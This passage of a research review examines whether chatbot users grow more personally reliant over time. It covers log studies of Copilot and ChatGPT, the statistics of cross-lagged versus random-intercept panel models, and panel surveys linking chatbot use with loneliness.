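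The researchers drew two samples from these conversations. One contained about 1,000 conversations from each day and showed how Copilot use as a whole was changing. The other contained the full histories of 11,905 users, with about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and another group for 50 or more. Sampling users this way gave the researchers enough heavy users to study, whereas a simple random sample would have consisted mostly of people who used Copilot a few times. They defined high activity as 26 or more active days, medium as 11 to 25 and low as 10 or fewer.

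Hicke and Tomlinson then divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. They measured how much people wrote and how long their sentences were, and used a language model to classify each conversation by topic, what the user wanted and whether the chatbot completed the task.

Copilot use as a whole changed considerably in six months. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and requests to write or edit something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed much less. Their sentences became 6–10% longer, they completed 0–2% more tasks, and the number of topics and purposes they brought to Copilot fell by roughly 10–30%. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that, compared with the changes within users, the changes in the whole population were about three times as large and the differences between activity groups about ten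 times as large.

Newcomers explain much of the gap between how the population changed and how individuals changed. Among people who used Copilot on only one to four days, those who started later in the year behaved more like the later population. They had little time to learn, so they probably arrived with different habits. Heavy users also wrote longer sentences and brought more complex, work-related tasks than light users early in their histories. Most of the difference between heavy and light users in September had therefore been there from the start, though someone comparing the two groups only then might have attributed it to practice.

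One weakness is that the activity groups depend on what people did later. Someone who started in mid-September could not reach 26 active days before the data ended, so the high-activity group contains few late starters. This probably makes the gap between the groups look smaller than it is, because late starters tended to resemble heavy users. Opposite changes in different people might also cancel out in the averages, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge.

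For AI companionship, the larger problem is that the study classified topics and intents but did not measure reliance. A woman might ask Copilot about her sister once a week in April and once a week in September, but stop asking anyone else in between. Her topics would be the same in both quarters. The thirty topic categories also don't include relationships or personal reflection. A conversation about a failing marriage might be classified under health, which covers mental well-being, or under religion and philosophy, which covers the search for meaning. The closest category to casual company, small talk, made up 2.4% of light users' conversations and 1.5% of heavy users', and it declined slightly over the heavy users' histories. The study therefore shows no sign that people drifted from work into chatting, but Copilot was mainly a search tool and few people seem to have used it for company.

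The results also depend on the dataset. Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Individuals again changed little compared with the population, but the specific changes often differed from those on Copilot, and light and heavy users were much more alike than on Copilot. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, so it can count one person as several or a household as one person. Its users also resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than its typical ones. Researchers often use WildChat because it is public, but it is a poor basis for claims about how ordinary users change.

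### Three hundred donated ChatGPT histories

A study of ChatGPT seems to point the other way. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and four European countries to download and donate their ChatGPT histories. Three hundred people did, contributing about 825,000 turns (a turn is a message and its reply). The histories run from December 2022 to January 2026, a much longer period than the Copilot data covers.

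The language model GPT-4o classified each turn by whether the person was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. Between May 2024 and mid-2025, the share of participants with at least one companion turn in a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70%. The share who revealed some personal information rose from 60–70% in the early months to more than 90% later, and they also revealed more kinds of information.

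Counting people with at least one companion turn exaggerates the change if people use ChatGPT more. If every turn has a 5% chance of being a companion turn, someone with 10 turns a month has a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and someone with 24 turns has a 71% chance. The share of people who disclose something has the same problem. Karnam and colleagues also report a measure that avoids it, the average percentage of each participant's turns that are companion turns, which rose from 5.7% to 9.1%. That is a relative increase of about 60%, but more than 90% of the average participant's turns were still about something else.

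This 3.4-point rise may reflect new people arriving rather than people changing, because the participants did not all start at the same time. Their histories span 714 days on average, while the period analysed covers almost three years, so many participants were absent from the early months and count only towards the later averages.

The eligibility rule makes this problem worse. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and they donated their data from July 2025 onwards. Someone who joined in January 2023 could qualify with three or four conversations a month, while someone who joined in February 2025 and donated that July needed about 20. Recent joiners in the sample are therefore likely to use ChatGPT more often than earlier ones, and if frequent users treat it more as a companion, the average will rise even if nobody changes. Like the Character.AI survey,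 the study leaves out people who gave up early, so its results describe committed users. Its stated aim was to find trends and emerging risks, not to produce estimates for the population.

ChatGPT also changed during the study. Companion use rose after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, which made spoken conversation more natural. The share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like features, such as expressions of feeling, rose from about 30% to about 60%, while the share of participants' messages that treated it as human-like stayed between 20% and 30%. Karnam and colleagues therefore attribute the increasingly human-like tone to the model rather than its users. ChatGPT made more suggestions about how to continue, and the share of conversations in which people followed at least one rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost 50% afterwards.

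The new tone may have affected the measurement too. GPT-4o classified whether someone was treating ChatGPT as a companion using the whole conversation, including ChatGPT's replies. Its labels matched those of human judges on 72% of the turns they checked. If warmer replies made a "companion" label more likely, the companionship figure would rise even if people wrote the same things as before. The disclosure figures are less vulnerable to this bias because GPT-4o was given only the participants' messages for those.

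If a warmer model led people to confide more, they did change, and a company should want to know that. But the cause would be the model's design rather than the accumulated effect of heavy use, and the remedy would differ. The donated histories could help separate these causes. Researchers could compare each person's first and last quarters, as Hicke and Tomlinson did, then check whether people who joined at different times changed together in the months after May 2024. A simultaneous change would suggest that the model was the cause, whereas a rise that began a few months after each person joined would suggest habit.

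The two studies conflict less than they appear to. One followed new users of a search-like assistant for up to six months, and the other followed committed ChatGPT users for years, through a major change in the product. They also measured different things. Most people may keep the same topics while a minority's chats gradually become more personal.

### Heavy voice users over three months

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, looked for such a minority among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode over three months. Heavy users were those who, on at least one day, were among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages. Automated classifiers checked each conversation for emotional signs, such as seeking support or expressing affection, so no researcher had to read it.

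Most of these heavy users rarely or never showed any given sign. The signs were concentrated in about a tenth of users, and a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. Heavy use therefore often occurs without much emotional use, and an average over all heavy users would reveal little about the people of most concern.

Phang and colleagues measured change among users with at least 14 days of activity by fitting a straight line to each user's daily share of conversations with each sign. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but some rose. They conclude that people generally did not change much, and that a small group changed noticeably in one direction or the other. They could not tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the increases.

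The way people entered the study may explain some of the downward slopes. A man who normally sends 40 voice messages a day might send 400 on the day after a break-up. If he enters the study that day, his line will slope downwards as he returns to normal. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Starting each person's line a week or two after they entered would reduce it.

Some of the rising lines are probably chance. If someone has one conversation a day for 14 days, each with a constant 10% chance of showing a sign, the standard error of their slope is about 2 percentage points a day. Chance alone could therefore easily produce a line that climbs 26 points from the first day to the last. Researchers can check by shuffling the order of each person's days many times and refitting the lines. If the real data contain many more steep rises than the shuffled data, some people really are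 becoming more emotional in their conversations.

Even then, the study could not show how these people became heavy users, because it followed them only after they had reached the top 1,000.

### Traits that people bring with them

If heavy users differ from the start, voice mode gives one clue as to how. In an earlier sample of ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found most emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. But when OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned people to voice or text in a trial, they found no clear evidence that the voice users themselves showed more of these signs. The researchers infer that people who want emotional conversations choose voice. This also gives reason to doubt Karnam and colleagues' suggestion that speaking makes people treat ChatGPT as a companion. In their data, 35.2% of spoken turns were companion turns, compared with 13.7% of other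 turns, but the participants had chosen when to speak.

The trial also measured participants' loneliness and social contact at the start. Lonelier people later showed more signs of emotion in their conversations, and people with less social contact used ChatGPT for longer. The second link was weak, with a correlation of −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in time spent. Some participants had already used ChatGPT before the trial, so earlier use might have affected how lonely they were when it began.

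None of these studies isolates reflectiveness, the tendency to examine one's own feelings and choices, which is a serious gap for research on personal, reflective reliance. Topic labels cannot isolate it either, because a person whose first ten conversations are about their marriage may be reflective by nature or may be discussing it only because they are getting divorced.

Researchers could question people before their first conversation and, with their consent, link the answers to their chat logs. They might ask how often people write in a diary or talk decisions over with friends, how lonely they are, and how easily they trust and depend on others, which psychologists call attachment style. Suppose personal conversations make up 25% of reflective people's use in their first week and 26% after six months, while the share for others goes from 8% to 9%. The 17-point gap between the groups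 was already there in the first week. If both groups instead start at 8% and only the reflective people rise to 25%, the trait predicts who changes after starting, but researchers would still have to find out whether the chatbot caused the change.

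## Using panel surveys to separate stable differences from change

A panel study questions the same people at several time points, called waves. It can measure things that chat logs don't record, such as how lonely people are or whether they have stopped asking their friends for advice. If it measures both use and reliance at each wave, researchers can check which tends to change first. The answer depends heavily on the statistical model, and the model psychologists used most for decades can show an effect where there is none.

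### The cross-lagged panel model

Suppose a researcher measures people's chatbot use, U, and their reliance, R, every three months. The cross-lagged panel model (CLPM) predicts each variable from the earlier values of both:

Rₜ = a + bRₜ₋₁ + cUₜ₋₁ + error

Uₜ = d + fUₜ₋₁ + gRₜ₋₁ + error

The coefficients b and f describe how strongly people's scores persist from one wave to the next. Researchers are usually more interested in the cross-lagged paths, c and g. If two people had the same reliance score at the previous wave but one used the chatbot one unit more, c is the expected difference in their reliance now. Many researchers have read c as the effect of use on reliance, reasoning that the model already accounts for people's earlier reliance.

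*Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) describes a review of 270 studies of how two variables influence each other over time. More than 90% of the models used in those studies were cross-lagged panel models (CLPMs), and 39% of the studies had only two waves of data.

### How stable differences produce a false effect

Imagine that use and reliance each consist of a stable trait and random noise in equal parts, and that neither affects the other. The noise might come from a busy week or a careless answer. People who are inclined to heavy use also tend to be inclined to reliance, so the two traits correlate at 0.5. The survey would then produce these correlations:

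| Scores | What links them | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance at waves 1 and 2 | The same trait, which makes up half the variance of each score | 0.5 |
| Use and reliance at wave 1 | Two traits that correlate at 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Use at wave 1 and reliance at wave 2 | The same two traits | 0.25 |

For standardised scores, the path from use to reliance equals the last of these correlations minus the product of the other two, divided by one minus the square of the correlation within wave 1:

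c = (0.25 − 0.25 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.25²) = 0.125 / 0.9375 = 0.13.

The path from reliance to use is also 0.13, because the example treats the two variables alike. A researcher would conclude that use and reliance increase each other, although neither affects the other. With 500 participants, the standard error would be about 0.04, so both paths would be highly significant. *Effect Size Guidelines for Cross-Lagged Effects* (2022) classes 0.03 as small, 0.07 as medium and 0.12 as large, so both would also count as large effects.

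Suppose Anna and Ben both have an average reliance score at wave 1, but Anna uses the chatbot far more. Heavy users tend to have a higher stable level of reliance, so Anna's score is probably low for her and will tend to rise towards her usual level at wave 2. If her use was two standard deviations above average, the model predicts a wave 2 reliance score 0.27 standard deviations above average. This prediction is correct, but it would be a mistake to attribute the rise to her use, because a single earlier score is too noisy a measure of someone's stable level to adjust for it fully.

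The formula comes from Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, which turned many psychologists against the CLPM. Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, extends it to any number of variables and shows that stable differences can also hide a real effect or reverse its sign. To adapt one of Cao's examples to chatbots, suppose that people who generally use a chatbot more are generally less lonely, with a correlation of −0.5 between their stable levels. Suppose also that using it more than usual makes a person lonelier at the next wave, with a true effect of 0.10, but loneliness has no effect on use. If stable and temporary variation are equally large and half of each temporary deviation persists to the next wave, the CLPM gives −0.01 for the effect of use on loneliness and −0.07 for the effect of loneliness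 on use. A researcher would miss the harm and wrongly conclude that loneliness reduces use.

False effects are common in real data too. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* reports a test of the CLPM on random pairs of variables from a large longitudinal study, chosen only on the condition that the two correlated at between 0.20 and 0.70. The model produced significant "effects" in 98% of the pairs, and their median size was larger than the median in the published literature. Some of these variables may influence each other, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them do.

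### Separating stable levels from temporary deviations

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman proposed an alternative, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model (RI-CLPM). It first splits each score into three parts:

Uₜ = average use at wave t + the person's stable level of use + uₜ

Rₜ = average reliance at wave t + the person's stable level of reliance + rₜ

The wave average includes anything that shifts everyone's score equally, such as a new version of the chatbot. The stable level, or random intercept, is how far the person usually scores above or below that average. The temporary deviation, uₜ or rₜ, is what remains. If the average reliance score at wave 3 is 4 and Anna's stable level is 2 points above average, her expected score is 6. If she scores 7, her deviation is +1.

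The lagged paths then connect only the deviations:

rₜ = βrₜ₋₁ + γuₜ₋₁ + error

uₜ = δuₜ₋₁ + θrₜ₋₁ + error

Here β and δ measure how much a deviation persists from one wave to the next. The path γ measures whether people are more reliant than usual at the next wave when they use the chatbot more than they usually do. The path θ measures whether they use it more than usual at the next wave when they are more reliant than usual. The stable levels of use and reliance may still correlate, and the model estimates that correlation separately. In the example that gave a false effect of 0.13, a correctly fitted RI-CLPM would find lagged paths of 0 and a correlation of 0.5 between the stable levels.

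The "stable" level in an RI-CLPM includes any lasting reliance that chatbot use created before the first wave, so the model can miss that effect.

The model needs at least three waves. With only two, a correlation of 0.5 between people's reliance scores could mean that half the variation is stable and the rest vanishes between waves, or that none is stable and half of each deviation carries over. A third wave can distinguish these explanations, because the correlation between waves 1 and 3 would still be 0.5 if half the variation is stable, but would fall to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if half of each deviation carries over.

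The same method works when scores mix stable differences with temporary deviations. Suppose the correlation is 0.60 between neighbouring waves and 0.52 between waves 1 and 3. The correlation falls by 0.40 over the first interval (from 1 to 0.60) and by 0.08 over the second. The ratio, 0.08/0.40 = 0.2, is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next wave. The stable share of the variance is then (0.60 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

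Counting the unknowns also gives a minimum of three waves. Two variables measured at two waves yield 10 variances and covariances, and the CLPM has 10 unknowns. The RI-CLPM adds three more, the variances of the two stable levels and their covariance, so two waves are too few. Three waves yield 21 variances and covariances for 20 unknowns. Cao proves that three waves can be enough, but also that no number of waves is enough if deviations carry over in full from each wave to the next, because a permanent deviation looks the same as a stable level.

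The stable share varies considerably between outcomes. In a study of young people in Tokyo surveyed at ages 10, 12 and 14, Usami estimated that stable differences made up 25% of the variance in depressive symptoms at age 10, 55% for sleep duration and 75% for body mass index. When the stable share is higher, CLPM and RI-CLPM estimates tend to differ more, and less variation is left for estimating the lagged paths.

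### The dispute over which model to use

Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, simulated data under realistic assumptions and found that the CLPM was very likely to report effects that did not exist and sometimes underestimated real ones. The strongest defence of the CLPM is that it suits a different question from the RI-CLPM. Orth, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Prospective Effects in Longitudinal Research*, give the example of whether children with warm parents develop higher self-esteem than children with colder parents. If each parent's warmth barely changes, the RI-CLPM cannot detect such an effect, however large, because it estimates effects only from times when parents are warmer or colder than usual. Likewise, someone worried about AI companionship may care more about years of heavy use than about an unusually heavy month.

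Orth and colleagues also compared seven models of the relationship between low self-esteem and depression, using ten samples of 326 to 8,259 people. Only the CLPM and the RI-CLPM produced usable estimates in every sample. The RI-CLPM fitted the data better, but its estimates of the effect of self-esteem on depression varied more across samples, spanning 0.19 compared with 0.09 for the CLPM. Its confidence intervals were also nearly twice as wide, so a study using it would need almost four times as many people for the same precision.

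Consistent CLPM estimates across samples are weak evidence that the estimates are correct. In the example with no effects, the CLPM would still estimate an effect of about 0.13 in every large sample, because the same stable differences would be present each time. Fit also matters more than Orth and colleagues allow, because a model that badly misrepresents stable differences cannot adjust for them. They argue that researchers should choose a model by their question rather than its fit, but they acknowledge that the CLPM wrongly implies that people's relative standing eventually becomes unpredictable. In the example, it implies that reliance at wave 1 correlates at 0.27 with reliance at wave 3 and 0.15 with reliance at wave 4, while the true correlation stays at 0.5.

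Orth and colleagues are right that the effects of long-lasting differences matter, and the RI-CLPM does not estimate them. But the CLPM estimates them only if it adjusts for all the other ways habitually heavy users differ from light users. Otherwise, its coefficient can help predict which of two equally reliant people will score higher in three months, but it does not show that cutting down would help.

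Adding earlier waves to the CLPM as predictors improves the adjustment, and Usami notes that Lüdtke and Robitzsch have defended this version of the model. But each added wave may improve it only slightly. In the example, using two earlier waves instead of one gives use at each wave a false effect of 0.06, and these sum to 0.125, barely less than the original 0.13. With ten earlier waves, the sum would still be 0.05.

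*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, argues that adjusting for measured variables is often defensible and that researchers should not add random intercepts automatically. Researchers can deal with confounding by measuring its causes and adjusting for them, or by using a random intercept to stand in for stable causes they did not measure. With the first approach, they may miss some causes, while a random intercept does not remove causes that change during the study, such as a break-up.

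Shared causes that change over time can produce false effects in the RI-CLPM. *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models* (Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues, 2026) simulated people whose temporary circumstances, such as illness or conflict at home, affected two variables at once and lasted from one wave to the next. Neither variable affected the other, but the RI-CLPM still gave positive estimates for effects in both directions.

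Sorjonen and colleagues also reanalysed data on 1,856 Dutch teenagers, in which lower self-esteem than usual predicted more emotional eating a year later (−0.12). They then reversed the time order. If self-esteem reduces emotional eating, then among teenagers who end up at the same level of emotional eating, those with higher self-esteem should have started with more of it. The reversed coefficient should therefore be positive, but it was also −0.12, so they conclude that the original effect may be an artefact. This result is a reason for doubt but does not prove the effect is spurious, because a real effect can also fail the reversed test if something else moves both variables within each wave.

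Omitting causes that change over time can make people look more stable than they are. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024), in *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component*, discuss simulations in which this omission made the RI-CLPM estimate stable differences between people where none existed. A large share of stable variance in a chatbot study therefore doesn't prove a lasting trait.

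Hamaker (2023) argues in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* that researchers have focused too narrowly on how to model correlational panel data. She recommends that they think harder about how quickly a process operates, state their questions more precisely and consider other designs. In *Causal Effects of Time-Varying Exposures*, Mulder, Luijken and colleagues (2024) compare the usual panel models with an alternative that weights people so that heavier and lighter users have similar measured histories. Weighting relies less on assumptions about the form of each relationship, but researchers must still have measured the confounders.

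The RI-CLPM or a closely related model is the better starting point for testing whether people become more reliant after using a chatbot more than they usually do. The effect of years of heavy use is harder to estimate, and neither model does it well. A study of new adopters is more likely to succeed, because researchers can observe reliance as it develops.

### Social media, video games and internet use

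Media researchers began using the RI-CLPM during a heated debate over whether social media makes teenagers unhappy. According to Przybylski and Orben (2024), earlier studies had found a very small negative correlation between social media use and adolescent mental health. This correlation did not show whether teenagers became less satisfied when they used social media more, or used it more when they were less satisfied.

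*Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019) applied RI-CLPMs to data on 12,672 people aged 10 to 15 from a yearly British survey. In the median results from many versions of the analysis, using social media more than usual predicted slightly lower life satisfaction at the next wave (−0.05), and being more satisfied than usual predicted slightly less social media use (−0.02). Orben and colleagues called both effects trivial. Among girls, they found small effects in both directions for most areas of life, ranging from −0.04 to −0.09 for social media use predicting satisfaction and from −0.07 to −0.11 for satisfaction predicting social media use.

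By the benchmarks mentioned earlier, −0.05 lies between a small and a medium effect. It can still be called "trivial", because the benchmarks are based on how large such effects usually are in psychology rather than how much they matter. An effect of −0.05 means that a teenager whose use was one standard deviation above their usual level would be expected to score only a twentieth of a standard deviation lower on satisfaction at the next wave. The effect could still be much larger for a minority of teenagers.

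In a large survey, even a very small effect can be statistically significant. *Examination of the temporal sequence between social media use and well-being*, a study of a representative sample of adults, found that an extra hour of social media a day predicted a drop in life satisfaction of 0.002 points a year later (p < 0.001). A one-point increase in life satisfaction predicted about seven and a half minutes less social media a day. The raw coefficients, −0.002 and −0.127, are in different units, so their sizes cannot be compared directly.

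These studies relied on self-reported time online. In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre and colleagues (2022) instead obtained logged playing times from the publishers of seven games. They followed 38,935 players for six weeks and found little or no evidence that playing for longer affected well-being. The same combination of logs and repeated questionnaires would let chatbot studies avoid self-reports of use, which reliant people may overestimate.

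Research on problematic internet use is the closest comparison to worries about AI companionship. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (Marttila, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) analyzes data from 753 Finnish adults surveyed six times, at six-month intervals, from 2021 to 2023. Its dynamic panel model also removes stable differences but lets one variable affect the other within the same wave.

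| Interval | Problematic use to loneliness | Loneliness to problematic use |
|---|---|---|
| Same wave | 0.138 | 0.118 |
| Six months later | −0.037 (not significant) | 0.038 (not significant) |
| Twelve months later | 0.055 (not significant) | −0.009 (not significant) |

When people had more trouble controlling their internet use than usual, they were also lonelier than usual, but neither problem predicted a later rise in the other. The link between the two in the same survey wave was modest. On average, a person's score for problematic use varied by 3.7 points around their own mean, on a scale from 0 to 56, and a rise of that size went with roughly 0.1 points more loneliness, on a scale from 0 to 6.

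The same-wave figures also do not show which problem comes first. Marttila and colleagues estimated the two directions in separate models, and something that causes both problems at once could produce a positive result in each. They got similar results when they included general mental health and stress, which makes those two explanations less likely but does not rule out others, such as a divorce.

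Marttila and colleagues also calculated what would happen if problematic use rose by one standard deviation and stayed there. Loneliness would initially rise by 0.138 standard deviations, and eventually by a total of 0.138/(1 − 0.047) = 0.145, where 0.047 is the share of a change in loneliness that carries over to the next wave. In this model, the two problems settle at a slightly higher level instead of spiralling upwards. But the calculation assumes that the association within each wave is an effect of problematic use on loneliness. The survey also could not detect a spiral that rose and subsided within six months.

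### Choosing the interval between waves

The right interval between surveys depends on how long an effect takes to appear and how quickly it fades. Marttila and colleagues repeat an old example about aspirin, which does nothing within minutes, works well after a few hours and has little effect the next day. They also describe a person who starts using the internet heavily four months after the first survey and feels lonelier a month later. By the second survey, both scores are high, so the changes appear simultaneous even though the heavy internet use came first.

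The interval between surveys can change the size of the lagged effect. Suppose half of any unusual use or reliance persists from one month to the next, and one unit of extra use raises reliance by 0.20 a month later. Over an interval of *k* months, the lagged effect is *k* × 0.20 × 0.5*ᵏ*⁻¹, because the influence can pass from use to reliance in any one of the *k* months and halves in each of the others.

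| Months between waves | Lagged effect of use on reliance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.001 |

If two teams studied this same process, the one that surveyed people every year would find nothing, and the one that surveyed them every six months would probably need a large sample to find anything. The lagged effect also understates the effect of a lasting change. If people in this example kept their use one unit higher permanently, their reliance would eventually settle 0.20/(1 − 0.5) = 0.40 higher.

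Very short intervals between waves can miss habits that take months to form, and people who fill in the same questionnaire every week may repeat their previous answers. The questions must also match the interval. If waves are a month apart but a question asks about the past six months, the previous answer will already have covered five of those months, and the score will seem more stable than the behaviour is.

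Nobody yet knows the right interval between survey waves for studying personal, reflective reliance. A sensible first study might have six or more monthly waves, so researchers could examine effects over one month, two months and longer. Two waves a year apart would be a poor choice even with a large sample. If the waves are unevenly spaced, researchers should not constrain the lagged paths to be equal, because an effect over one month is a different quantity from an effect over four months.

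### Dropout and measurement error

Some participants drop out of panel studies, and they may be the ones whose lives changed most. In the Finnish study, 1,530 people answered the first survey, but the analysis included only the 753 who answered all six. Marttila and colleagues found no significant differences between these participants and the Finnish population in characteristics such as age and income. This reduces the concern about dropout, but people of the same age and income may still differ in how internet use affects them.

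In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 new chatbot users become 3 points more reliant and the rest do not change, so the average effect is 0.6 points. If half of those 20 skip the final survey, the average among the remaining 90 people is only 10 × 3 / 90 = 0.33 points. Restricting the analysis to people who answered every survey can therefore nearly halve the estimated effect, even if every answer is accurate.

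Orth and colleagues used full information maximum likelihood, which uses the answers people gave even if they missed some waves. It corrects for dropout if those answers explain who left. In the example, it would help if the 10 missing people had reported rising reliance at an earlier wave, but not if their reliance changed only after their last answer. Researchers should therefore keep surveys short, send a few essential questions to people who stop responding, and continue to survey people who have given up the chatbot, since they are often the most informative about whether reliance fades.

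Measurement error is a bigger problem for the RI-CLPM than a scale's overall reliability suggests. The stable level captures what a person's answers have in common across waves, so random error ends up in the temporary deviations, which are the only part the lagged paths use. In the Finnish study, the loneliness scale had a reliability of about 0.86, which implies that roughly 14% of the variation in scores was error. Only 23.5% of the variation was within people, so as a rough estimate, error could make up 0.14/0.235, or 60%, of the within-person variation in loneliness. For the longer scale of problematic use, with a reliability of 0.95, the same calculation gives about 24%.

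Random measurement error usually makes lagged effects look smaller than they are. If half the variation in people's deviations from their usual use is random error, a true effect of 0.20 will look more like 0.10. A scale that distinguishes lonely people from others well may therefore be poor at detecting whether someone has become a little lonelier between surveys.

Some models estimate the error separately. The best-known is STARTS, which splits each score into a stable trait, a slowly changing part and random error. It requires at least four waves, and Usami notes that stable estimates may require around ten. In the comparison by Orth and colleagues, it often produced impossible results, such as negative variances, or no solution. For most chatbot studies, it will be more practical to use several good questions for each concept and model the answers to each question instead of adding them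 up. Researchers should also check that the questions keep the same meaning from wave to wave. For example, "I talk to it as I would to a friend" may mean something different once the chatbot can speak aloud.

### What a researcher should report

Researchers should choose the model, the interval and the main outcome before they see the data. With seven models available, someone who tries them all can easily find one that gives the desired answer, a risk that Orth and colleagues also point out. Reporting the CLPM alongside the RI-CLPM is still useful if the main analysis was fixed in advance. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2026), in *Are Cross-Lagged Effect Estimates Larger in the Traditional Cross-Lagged Panel Model*, compared the two models on 5 studies of self-esteem and depression and 14 studies of school achievement and academic self-concept. In both comparisons, the RI-CLPM gave smaller effects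 with larger standard errors. Their derivations also show that the CLPM's estimates are most likely to be larger when the stable levels correlate strongly and the within-person effects are small. If a chatbot study finds an effect only with the CLPM, stable differences between people are therefore a likely explanation.

A table of the correlations between all variables at all waves takes up little space and lets readers check the results. They can see, for example, whether the correlations level off as the waves get further apart, as they would if people had stable levels. The report should also give the stable share of each variable, the associations within each wave, the number of people who answered at each wave, how those who left differed from those who stayed, and which life events the questionnaire covered.

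Standardised effects from an RI-CLPM are usually based on the standard deviation around a person's own level, which can be much smaller than the standard deviation between people. In the Finnish data, the standard deviation of loneliness is 0.74 points within people and 1.66 points overall. A standardised effect of 0.10 therefore means 0.07 points if it is based on the within-person standard deviation and 0.17 points if it is based on the overall one. Authors should say which they used and also give the result in the original units.

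A non-significant path should be reported with its confidence interval, because "no significant effect" can mean either that the effect is negligible or that the estimate is too imprecise to tell. In the Finnish study, the six-month effect of problematic use on loneliness has a 95% interval of about −0.09 to 0.02, so any harmful effect over six months is probably very small, measurement error aside. The twelve-month effect has an interval of about −0.02 to 0.13, which includes both no effect and a large one by the usual benchmarks.

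## What panel studies of chatbot users have found

Few researchers have surveyed the same chatbot users more than once, and fewer have done so three or more times. The largest four-wave study gives clearer evidence that isolated people turn to chatbots than that using chatbots makes people more isolated.

### Isolation and social use over a year

The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn ran that study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, with four surveys spaced four months apart. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 adults answered at least one survey. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia. A total of 979 adults answered all four surveys, and another 466 answered three.

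In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots in the past four months for social purposes, such as asking for advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations and seeking companionship. They also answered a single question about how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt over the same period, and completed a broader measure of social connection. The timing is sensible because each answer covers only the period since the previous survey.

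People who reported more isolation on the single question used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more reported more isolation four months later. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second result for this question, but Hedrih reports both.) People who scored as less connected on the broader measure also used chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

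Between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use in each survey, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year, so there was no general shift towards AI companionship in this sample. Because most participants reported no social use, the results depend heavily on the contrast between some use and none. They provide little evidence about what happens when someone increases their use from half an hour a day to three hours.

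Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, such as moving house, a break-up, a new relationship or becoming a parent. A break-up tended to lower people's sense of connection four months later, but it did not lead them to use chatbots more, which makes break-ups less worrying as a confounder. A list of events does not capture slower troubles, though, such as a deepening depression or a friendship that fades over a year.

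### Why the two measures give different results

Dunn's explanation is that one of the two measures changes more easily than the other. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says she would not expect chatbot use to change people's whole self-image, and that its effect appears instead in their feelings of isolation. This is plausible, since someone who has had good friends for twenty years will probably still describe themselves as connected after a lonely winter.

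Measurement error offers a less interesting explanation. A single question is usually a noisier measure than a scale with several, and noise makes it harder to adjust for how isolated people already were. Suppose that isolation doesn't change at all in four months, that chatbot use has no effect on it, and that isolated people use chatbots more (a correlation of 0.3). If half the variation in the answers to the single question is noise, a model that adjusts only for the previous answer will give a false path from use to later isolation of

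0.3 × √0.5 × (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.3² × 0.5) = 0.11.

If only a tenth of the variation in the broader measure is noise, the same formula gives 0.03. A noisy question could therefore produce an apparent harm that mostly disappears with a better scale. A model that separates out stable levels would avoid the problem in this example because isolation is entirely stable.

The two results may also differ less than they seem to. If one path were 0.06 and the other 0.04, each with a standard error of 0.025, only the first would be statistically significant, but the gap between them could easily be due to chance. To claim that chatbots affect isolation but not connection, researchers would need to test whether the two paths differ.

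Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. With two measures and two directions, there are four main paths to test. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one reached significance (1 − 0.95⁴). The risk of a false positive matters most for the path from use to isolation, which appeared with only one measure. The path from loneliness to use is better supported because it appeared with both.

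Some accounts of the study use more causal language than the paper. The Association for Psychological Science writes that increased chatbot use "led to" more isolation, while the abstract uses "predicted". Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite the study as an example of observational research that cannot separate the effects of AI from existing differences in people's social lives.

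### Whether heavy use becomes more personal

Zhang and colleagues' follow-up of Character.AI users comes closest to testing whether heavy users go on to use chatbots in more personal ways. They surveyed 1,182 users between September 2024 and September 2025, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They checked whether people with higher intensity scores in the first survey reported more companionship use and self-disclosure in the second, adjusting for initial levels of both.

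By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the chatbots. The main analysis includes them and gives them a score of zero for intensity, companionship and self-disclosure. A second analysis leaves them out.

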